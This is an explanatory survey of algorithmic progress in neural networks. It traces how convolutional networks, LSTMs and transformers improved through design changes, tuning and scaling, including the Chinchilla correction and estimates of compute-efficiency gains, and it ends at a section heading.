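Convolutional networks kept improving after the 2012 ImageNet result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of later designs and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, which amounts to halving every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet, and half as much arithmetic per pass.

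Much of this gain came from changes to the networks' design, not just tuning. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections, automated searches over architectures, networks of a more suitable size and two new components. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training, and residual connections add a block's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct path back through many layers. Hernandez and Brown did not measure each contribution separately. The total also depends on training details. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy, the gain would have been a factor of 30, and smoothing the learning-rate schedule often made the later networks look two to four times as efficient.

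Karpathy did not add batch normalization or residual connections to the 1989 network, because they matter mainly in much larger networks. Some of the progress after 2012 was therefore not possible until large networks existed.

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) measured how much tuning alone could improve an existing network. The network was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with residual connections from 2015, and only its training recipe changed. Accuracy on ImageNet, counting only the network's first guess, rose from 75.3% with the original recipe to 80.4% with the best new one, which removes about a fifth of the mistakes. Part of that gain came from extra compute, because the best recipe used 600 passes through the data instead of 90. But a shorter recipe, with 100 passes on smaller training images, reached 78.1%, more than half of the improvement, with only a little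 over half as much arithmetic as the original. Luck doesn't explain the gain either, because repeating one of the new recipes with 100 different random seeds changed the result by only about 0.1 points.

Their most useful result for judging a new method is a comparison of ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 was more accurate when both used the training recipe tuned for ResNet-50 (79.9% to 79.6%), but less accurate when both used the one tuned for the transformer (79.2% to 80.4%). An engineer who tests a new algorithm with settings borrowed from an old one may therefore reject the better algorithm. That could happen to a brain-like method too, although the differences here are at most about one percentage point, and a method with a large advantage would still do better despite a poor recipe.

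Liu and colleagues separated the effects of training recipe and architecture in a similar way. They first trained ResNet-50 with methods developed for transformers, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Then they changed the design step by step, for example by enlarging the filters from 3-by-3 to 7-by-7 and removing most of the activation functions. The final network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, against 81.3% for a comparable transformer. The recipe contributed 2.7 points and the architecture 3.2, but that split depends on the recipe used, since Wightman and colleagues got another 1.6 points out of the unchanged ResNet-50 with a different one. Researchers had studied each of the design changes separately over the previous decade, but nobody had combined them all.

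By then convolutional networks were losing their lead. Transformers had moved into computer vision in 2020, and in 2025 and 2026 they are the usual choice for the largest general-purpose vision models. Convolutional networks remain common in medical imaging and on devices with limited speed or memory, such as phones and cameras. Meta's DINOv3, from August 2025, includes both types. Its main model is a vision transformer with seven billion parameters, and Meta also trained smaller ConvNeXt networks to imitate it and run on cheaper hardware.

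## LSTM: from 1991 to machine translation in 2016

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step in time, much as a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in a picture. It reads a sequence one step at a time, where a step might be a word or a hundredth of a second of sound, and combines each new input with its own outputs from the step before. Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a recurrent network with a protected memory, and by the mid-2010s it was the standard design for speech recognition and machine translation. Its central equation hardly changed after 2000, so the gains from later tuning are easier to see.

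### A memory cell with gates

To train a recurrent network, a program treats each time step as a layer and computes gradients backward from the last step to the first. A sequence of 100 steps therefore becomes a network 100 layers deep, and the gradient vanishes as it does in any deep network of sigmoid units. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed this problem in recurrent networks in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) points out that raising the learning rate doesn't help, because it enlarges the corrections for recent and distant inputs alike.

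Their remedy begins with a unit that outputs the sum of its inputs unchanged, so its slope is 1, and feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1. An error signal can then travel back through any number of steps without shrinking. This unit alone makes a poor memory, because the same input weight has to store one input and keep out all the later ones. Similarly, the same output weight has to read the memory and keep it from disturbing other units. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cite the thesis on these limits, which suggests that the self-connected unit goes back to 1991. They then added gates, first in a 1995 technical report. Gates are units with outputs between 0 and 1 that multiply the signals entering and leaving the memory.

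In the version that became standard, *x*ₜ is the current input, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the layer's previous output, and each *W*, *R* and *b* is a set of learned weights or biases:

- input gate (write): *i*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵢ*x*ₜ + *R*ᵢ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ)
- forget gate (keep): *f*ₜ = σ(*W*_f *x*ₜ + *R*_f *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*_f)
- output gate (read): *o*ₜ = σ(*W*ₒ*x*ₜ + *R*ₒ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₒ)
- candidate: *z*ₜ = tanh(*W*_z *x*ₜ + *R*_z *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*_z)
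- cell state: *c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*z*ₜ
- output: *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ tanh(*c*ₜ)

Suppose a cell holds 0.9 to mark that the subject of a sentence is plural. At an irrelevant word, the forget gate might be at 0.99, the input gate at 0.01 and the candidate at −0.7. The new state is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × (−0.7) = 0.884, so the memory barely changes. When the verb arrives, the output gate opens to 0.95 and the cell passes on 0.95 × tanh(0.884) = 0.67. During training, the error signal passing backward along the cell is multiplied at each step by the forget gate's value, here 0.99, so it shrinks only slightly. The 1997 cell had no forget gate, so its factor was exactly 1. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) treats this property as central to the design.

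Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the cell on artificial problems. In one, a network read 101 symbols and had to remember the first to predict the last. Ordinary backpropagation through time never succeeded within 5 million sequences, while LSTM succeeded in every trial, after 5,040 sequences on average. LSTM also solved a harder task with gaps of at least 1,000 steps.

LSTM needed little tuning. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber say they chose their architectures "quite arbitrarily", and in a test on an artificial grammar, only two of 150 runs failed across three learning rates and two layouts. LSTM also needed little computing power. Assuming six operations per parameter at each step, the 101-symbol task took about 32 billion operations, half as many as LeCun's 1989 postal digit reader.

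### From toy problems to translation

Real tasks took much longer, and several of the missing pieces were new ideas.

| Year | Step | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Hochreiter explains why the gradients vanish | Theory |
| 1995–1997 | Memory cell with input and output gates | New idea |
| 2000 | Forget gate | New idea |
| 2005 | Exact gradients replace truncated ones | Training recipe |
| 2006 | Training on unsegmented sequences | New idea |
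| 2007 | Several LSTM layers in a stack | Architecture, borrowed from other deep networks |
| 2009 | Victories in three handwriting contests | First competitive result |
| 2013 | Record on a speech benchmark | More layers, regularization and computing power |
| 2014 | Sequence-to-sequence translation | New way of using the network |
| 2016 | Google's translation system | Engineering and scale |

The original LSTM had no way to clear its own memory, whatever the learning rate. This fault did not show up in early tests, which reset the memory after every sequence, but a continuous stream of speech or text has no marked ends. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins pointed out in *Learning to Forget* (2000) that the cell state can then grow without limit until the network stops working. The original LSTM failed on continual versions of tasks that it had solved before. With forget gates, which let the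 network clear its memory, it solved them easily.

The next obstacle was labelling. A recording of speech comes with a transcript, but usually nobody has marked which hundredth of a second belongs to which sound. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) removed the need for such marks. At every step the network gives a probability to each possible label and to a blank. Repeated letters are merged and then blanks are dropped, so if the transcript is "ab" and the recording has three steps, five paths produce it: aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab, where the dash is a blank. The program multiplies the probabilities along each path, adds up the five products and trains the network to raise the total. Long recordings have too many paths to list, so an efficient algorithm computes the sum.

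Results on real data followed quickly. In *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves and Schmidhuber, neither of whom understood Arabic, reported 91.4% accuracy on data from an international Arabic reading contest, compared with 87.2% for the contest's winner. In 2009, 14 years after the technical report, stacked LSTMs won contests in connected French, Arabic and Farsi handwriting, with test sets known only to the organizers, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*. By a looser standard, the first competitive result came earlier, since LSTM roughly matched the usual speech systems on spoken digits in 2003 and beat them at spotting keywords in 2007.

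Speech recognition in general held out longer. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber (2008), in *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC*, got 24.6% of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) wrong. Five years later, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, brought the error down to a record 17.7%. Their comparisons suggest where the gain came from:

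| Network | Weights | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers of plain tanh units | 3.7 million | 37.6% |
| One wide LSTM layer | 3.8 million | 23.0% |
| Three narrower LSTM layers | 3.8 million | 18.6% |
| Three LSTM layers plus a pretrained network that predicts the next phoneme | 4.3 million | 17.7% |

A single layer did only slightly better than the 2008 network, so most of the improvement came with stacking layers. The gap between LSTM and tanh units is less certain than it looks, because the tanh network failed to learn with the noise that regularized the others, and each experiment was run only once.

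Computers in 1997 were too slow to produce this result. TIMIT's training set has 3,696 sentences of about 300 time steps each, and the three-layer network with an error of 18.6% made 124 passes through it. Training therefore took about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would have taken a year at 100 million operations a second, a reasonable speed for a workstation of the time. Nobody could have compared nine such networks, as Graves and colleagues did. TIMIT was already available, so a lack of data doesn't explain the delay on this benchmark.

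In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used one stack of LSTM layers to read a sentence into a list of numbers and another to write the translation from it. Splitting the work this way was a new idea. They also improved the translations by feeding in the source sentence backward, which looks more like tuning. Google put a much larger LSTM system into its translation service in 2016, according to the history of the design in Papernotes' *LSTM*. *RUDDER* (2018) lists records that LSTMs set around the same time in large-vocabulary speech recognition, text-to-speech synthesis and image captioning. The second interval, from the handwriting contests to broad practical use, was therefore about seven years.

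### The forget gate's starting bias

The forget gate brought back a mild form of the problem that LSTM was meant to solve. With small random weights and a bias of 0, the gate starts near σ(0) = 0.5, so the cell halves the backward signal at every step. After 20 steps, only 0.5²⁰, or about one millionth, is left. Changing just the starting bias to 1 puts the gate near σ(1) = 0.73, which leaves 0.73²⁰, or about 0.002, roughly 2,000 times as much.

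| Starting bias | Gate value | Signal left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The best initial bias depends on how long the network has to retain information. To keep half of the signal over 1,000 steps, the forget gate would have to start at 0.9993, which takes a bias of about 7.

Gers and colleagues had already recommended a positive bias in 2000. Fifteen years later, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, found that many practitioners didn't know about it and that recent papers didn't mention it. They warned that someone who leaves it out may wrongly conclude that an LSTM can't learn long-range patterns.

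They measured its effect while searching for better designs. The tasks included adding or subtracting numbers whose digits were scattered among irrelevant letters, predicting the next character in nested tags, and predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of English. The word-prediction task is scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 80 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 80 words. The LSTM's main rival was the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler cell from 2014.

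| Design | Arithmetic accuracy | Tag accuracy | Word perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM with a forget bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |
| LSTM without a forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |

The 2,000-fold difference in the starting signal changed the results by only a point or two. The bias is a parameter, so training can raise it from a low starting value as long as some signal gets through, and these experiments carried gradients back only 35 steps. The forget gate itself mattered far more, at least on the arithmetic and tag tasks.

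The search covered more than 10,000 architectures and 230,000 combinations of settings. Its three best designs all resembled the GRU, and none consistently beat both the GRU and the LSTM. Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that if much better designs exist, they are not trivial to find, though their search mostly tried small variations on known cells.

### What the settings were worth

In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) separated the effects of design and settings more systematically. They compared the standard cell with eight variants, each differing from it in one respect, on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. They tried 200 random settings for each of the 27 combinations of design and task. The 5,400 runs took nearly 15 years of processor time.

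No variant was significantly better than the standard cell. Removing the forget gate or the function that squashes the cell's output hurt performance on all three tasks. Removing the peepholes, connections that researchers had added around 2000 to give the gates access to the cell state, made no significant difference. In these tests, a decade and a half of small changes to the design had therefore produced little detectable improvement.

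The learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in results on every task, more than any other setting. The number of units came second, and momentum, which carries part of each training step into the next, accounted for less than 1%. These shares depend on the ranges tested, and the highest learning rate tested was 10,000 times the lowest. But the highest learning rate that worked well was up to a hundred times the lowest that did, and the settings interacted little. Greff and colleagues recommend starting at a learning rate of 1 and dividing it by ten until the results stop improving, which takes about half a dozen runs.

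At their average of 24 hours a run, that search takes a week. On a processor a hundred times slower, a plausible figure for the mid-1990s, it would take more than a year and a half. A slower computer can therefore make an easy tuning problem nearly hopeless.

More thorough tuning can change which design looks best. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used an automatic tuner to choose the settings for an LSTM and for each of two newer cells that had beaten it on the Penn Treebank. One was the recurrent highway network, and the other came from an automated search over thousands of candidates.

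| Design, with 23 to 25 million parameters | Published perplexity | Perplexity after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, performed best. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starts and concluded that a difference of 1.0 is reliable, so the LSTM's lead over the searched cell was real but small. They suspect that the highway network's inventors had tuned it more thoroughly than the LSTMs they compared it with.

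Tuning accounted for only part of the LSTM's 20-point improvement. The published figure comes from *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), which had already reduced perplexity from 114.5 by using dropout and a larger network. By 2017 researchers also had a better form of dropout and a way for the input and output layers to share their word representations. Without the new dropout, the retuned LSTM's perplexity rose to 64.5, and without the sharing it rose to 63.2. But the two newer cells had benefited from similar techniques when they set their records, so tuning does seem to explain the change in ranking.

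The good settings were also specific to the data. On a second collection of text, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with the settings found on the Penn Treebank and 65.9 after it was retuned on the new text. On a third collection, where the task was to predict single characters, Melis and colleagues came close to the record but didn't match it, probably because they trained for about a tenth as long as the record holder. Tuning one of the networks took about 1,500 runs, which is practical for a small model but not for a very large one.

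### A redesign 27 years later

This tuning didn't remove a limit built into the LSTM. Its gates depend on the layer's previous output, so a program can't calculate step 100 until it has finished step 99. A graphics processor that could do thousands of calculations at once has to wait. Experiments like those of Greff and colleagues, which used at most 200 units a layer on ordinary processors, would hardly have shown the delay.

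*xLSTM* (2024), from Hochreiter's group, removes that limit in one of its two new cells by dropping the connections from the previous output to the gates. A program can then process all the steps of a training text in parallel. The same cell replaces the single number *c* with a matrix *C*. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives its update as

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ*C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

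where *v*ₜ is the content to store and *k*ₜ is a key under which to store it. Multiplying the matrix by a vector similar to an old key retrieves the matching content. Where a layer of 64 old cells holds 64 numbers, a 64-by-64 matrix holds 4,096.

The other new cell keeps the old connections and a single-number memory. Both cells replace the input gate's sigmoid with an exponential function, so the gate can exceed 1 and a new input can outweigh everything stored before it. Suppose a cell has stored the value 1 with a weight of 1, its forget gate is at 1, and the value −1 arrives with an input gate of e³, or about 20. The sum becomes 1 − 20 = −19 and the total weight becomes 1 + 20 = 21. The cell divides the sum by the total weight and gets about −0.9, so the new value has almost replaced the old one.

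Other researchers soon adapted the design, for example to forecasting in *xLSTMTime* (2024) and to molecules in *MolGraph-xLSTM* (2025). In 2025 Hochreiter's group trained xLSTM 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. It performed about as well as other models of its size on standard tests. It generated text faster than they did because its memory stays the same size however long the text becomes.

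## Transformers: competitive at once, then improved for years

An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps information that may be useful later in a fixed-size memory. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every word and calculates directly how relevant each word is to every other. The first transformer paper set records in 2017, three years before GPT-3 and five years before ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement over those years came from better algorithms and how much from bigger computers and better data.

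### How attention works

The first LSTM translators of 2014 encoded each source sentence as one list of numbers and wrote the whole translation from it. That same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave a recurrent translator access to every source word. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes their method. Before writing each word, the program compares the writing network's current state with the reading network's state at each source word. It converts these comparisons into weights and gives the writing network a weighted average of the reading network's states.

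Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and dropped the recurrent networks. Their design also applies attention within a single text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying a token's list of numbers by three learned matrices gives three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key (multiply the lists item by item and add up the products) is a relevance score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values with those weights. For all tokens at once, the formula is

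Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d*ₖ is the length of each key.

Suppose the network is processing the verb in "the cats by the door were asleep" and needs to know whether the subject is plural. Let the keys have four numbers each, so that √*d*ₖ is 2, and consider only three of the words:

| Word | Dot product | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
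|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 1 (plural) |
| door | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | −1 (singular) |
| by | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 |

The output is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42, which leans towards plural. An LSTM would have had to store the plural when it read "cats" and preserve it until it reached the verb.

Dividing by √*d*ₖ is a small fix for the variance of the attention scores. If the numbers in the queries and keys are random with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of *d*ₖ. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of 64 numbers, so scores would typically range about 8 on either side of zero. A gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. The softmax's output then barely changes with the scores, so hardly any gradient gets through. Dividing by 8 brings the ratio down to 2.7. Apart from this factor, their formula was an existing form of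 attention that had done worse than Bahdanau's when the keys were long. Glorot and Bengio had also corrected a variance with one number per layer, by rescaling the starting weights, but their fix came decades after backpropagation, whereas this one was in the first transformer.

Each attention layer runs eight of these calculations side by side, with separate matrices, because a single average would blur different kinds of information. A small ordinary network then processes each token separately. Attention alone ignores word order, so the program adds numbers that encode each token's position.

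The design suits graphics processors because, during training, an attention layer can process all the tokens of a text at once instead of one after another. Information from the first token also reaches the last in a single step. But the layer compares every token with every other, so ten times as many tokens mean a hundred times as many comparisons.

### A record in the first paper

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on English-to-German translation. The usual metric was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations.

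| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system of 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Several of those LSTM systems combined | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Several convolutional networks combined, the previous record | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors, and the small one for 12 hours. The small one beat Google's single LSTM system with a seventh of the compute. On English-to-French translation, the large transformer also set a record, but the small one scored below the established systems.

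The first interval of zero leaves out work that nobody outside Google could see. A footnote to the paper credits one author with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants" and two others with spending long days building a new codebase, which greatly improved the results. It doesn't state how long this work took. The interval starts at the first public statement of an idea, so if a team waits to publish until its system works, the interval excludes all the earlier tuning.

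The transformer also benefited from a great deal of tuning done on other networks. Residual connections came from the image networks of 2015. Layer normalization, from 2016, rescales each token's numbers to a standard average and spread. The transformer was trained with the Adam optimizer, from 2014, which adjusts the step size for each parameter according to its recent gradients, and with dropout, which was older still. Training also included a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose steadily from near zero to about 0.0007 over 4,000 steps. The rate then fell to about 0.00014 by step 100,000.

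Later experiments partly show how much these parts contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that better normalization and a better optimizer each saved less than a factor of two in compute on small transformers. But when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, they found it nearly impossible to scale up training with more than 128 examples per step. Normalization can also affect whether a deep network trains at all. The 2017 design normalized after each block, and later versions normalized before it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, moved part of the normalization back to after the block. This helped slightly in a network with 24 layers, but a larger one with 28 layers broke down in all three attempts.

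Someone who thought of the transformer in 1997 would have had none of these parts, and would have needed about 7,000 years to train the large model at 100 million operations a second. The transformer's immediate success therefore shows how fast an idea can mature when the hardware, data and training methods already exist. A new learning algorithm that didn't use gradients could run on the same hardware but use far fewer of the existing training methods.

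### Few changes to the design

In 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer called GPT to predict the next token in ordinary text, and Google trained one called BERT to fill in missing words. Both could then learn particular language tasks from fairly small sets of labelled examples. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 14,000 times as many as training the large translation model. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the second interval is measured to a product that the public found broadly useful, it is just over five years instead of three.

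Researchers proposed many improvements to the transformer during this time. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues noticed that widely used systems such as GPT and BERT had adopted few of them. They re-implemented more than 40 variants in one codebase and trained them with the same hyperparameters on the same web text. Their baseline was nearly the 2017 design, but with the normalization moved and position handled more simply.

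| Version | Final loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 223 million parameters | 1.838 |
| GELU activation function | 1.838 |
| RMS normalization, a simpler form of layer normalization | 1.821 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 1.789 |
| Switch Transformer, with five times the parameters but similar arithmetic | 1.758 |
| Evolved Transformer, from an automated search | 1.863 |
| Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly | 2.053 |

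Most variants did no better than the baseline. The ones that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function, or changes that added parameters or slowed the network down. Several other helpful ones came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests whether a modification helps may depend on details of the surrounding program.

Fixed hyperparameters could have put some variants at a disadvantage, just as borrowed training recipes changed the ranking of ResNet-50 and a transformer in image recognition. Narang and colleagues checked this for the Universal Transformer by trying 25 more configurations. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best reduced the loss after a short run from 2.40 to 2.27, still worse than the baseline's 2.18. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to inspect the new implementations, and all six who replied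 confirmed that the code was correct.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 19 mostly newer modifications and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two modifications clearly improved average accuracy on 12 tests, by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, and five clearly reduced it. One of the two that improved accuracy was the change in normalization that later broke down at about three billion parameters.

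But their results at the larger size also show how someone tuning a model can miss an improvement. Seven promising modifications still beat the baseline at that size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but the one that had ranked first fell to sixth. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method and ran most methods only once. They could rule out large, easy gains at these sizes more confidently than small gains or gains that need a much bigger network.

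This record fits the view that people get close to a method's limit quickly. Convolutional networks kept changing for decades, whereas years of work on the transformer left its main components in place. The record is weaker evidence about commercial laboratories, which don't publish everything they use and can test changes on far larger models.

### The Chinchilla correction

The best-known tuning mistake in language models concerned how many parameters to use and how many tokens to train them on. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP for *N* parameters and *D* tokens, so with a fixed compute budget, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens.

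In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded from more than 400 training runs, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that model size and tokens should instead grow equally, about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher.

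| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6*ND* (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it got 67.5% right, over seven points more than Gopher. It also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

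The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs explains the result:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for having too little data. Gundlach and colleagues list the constants as *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give:

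| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, while its additional training data lowered it by 0.088. At this scale, even a slight reduction in loss takes a lot of compute. By the same formula, a model with the best balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that correcting the balance reduces the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four.

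Kaplan's group went wrong partly because of the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the loss by lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run. They used the same schedule, set for 130 billion tokens, for every model, and took their results for smaller amounts of data from partway through. Those losses were higher than in runs planned to stop there. At small budgets, this raised the losses of large models most, because they had seen the fewest tokens, so the best model size appeared to start lower and grow faster than it does. Most of their models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies also attributed the error to a fixed-length warm-up and the omission of some parameters from the count.

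The mistake lasted from January 2020 to March 2022. Byrnes's explanation, that it did little harm until training runs became huge, fits a calculation by Gundlach and colleagues. They derived a formula for how much more compute Kaplan's rule needs than the corrected one to reach the same loss:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess factor under Kaplan's rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
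| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the rule was harmless. Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget runs went up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, where the formula gives a waste factor of 2.4. Actual waste was lower because developers didn't follow the rule strictly. Under the rule, for example, GPT-3 would have had about 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion training tokens.

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter then became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio minimizes the loss only for a given training budget. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run for millions of users. The best ratio depends on which costs a developer wants to reduce, and developers have to tune it again when that changes.

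### From 22,000-fold to less than tenfold

Ho and colleagues tried to measure all such improvements together. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on the Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia text, and fitted a version of the loss formula in which each parameter and each token counts for a constant percentage more every year. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

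Ho and colleagues get a slightly shorter halving time, 7.8 months, when they pool their ten best versions. They use the pooled rate to calculate a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they call this a naive extrapolation and say their data don't directly show a gain that large. They attribute a factor of about seven to the transformer itself, with an uncertainty range of three to 46. Their method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

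A further weakness is the assumption that an algorithm has the same value at every scale. Newer models used both newer algorithms and far more compute, so the effect of scale could easily look like steady invention in the fit. Another is the assumption that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, says that correcting this second assumption might cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine, and calls the criticism potentially devastating.

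In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components were activation functions, position encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. No single change reduced the compute needed by a factor of two, and most reduced it by less than a factor of 1.5. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. The total was still under 100 after including gains that other researchers had reported for innovations the experiments didn't cover.

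They then asked whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers (with most of the improvements since 2017 removed) in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate for each family. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that the loss fell as a power of compute:

| Network | Exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the remaining loss |
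|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Retro transformer | −0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | −0.093 | 1,700 times |

A small difference in exponents becomes a large difference in compute over a long range. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The modern transformer's newer components gave it a much smaller advantage over the retro transformer, and that advantage was about the same at every size tested.

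Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and combined them with the Chinchilla correction:

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both are scale-dependent. Better data or untested innovations might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and 22,000.

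On this account, most of the apparent progress after 2017 came from one invention, the transformer, becoming more valuable as budgets grew. A series of ever-larger but otherwise identical transformers seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

However, this conclusion extrapolates from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to budgets 100,000 times larger. Even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a budget within the range of the experiments, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the gap between the exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger. The two scale-dependent changes dominated throughout this range, so the share of progress that came from scale is more certain than the total. The training sequences had only 128 tokens, which may understate the advantage of attention on long texts. But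 few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

### Byrnes's accounting and nanochat

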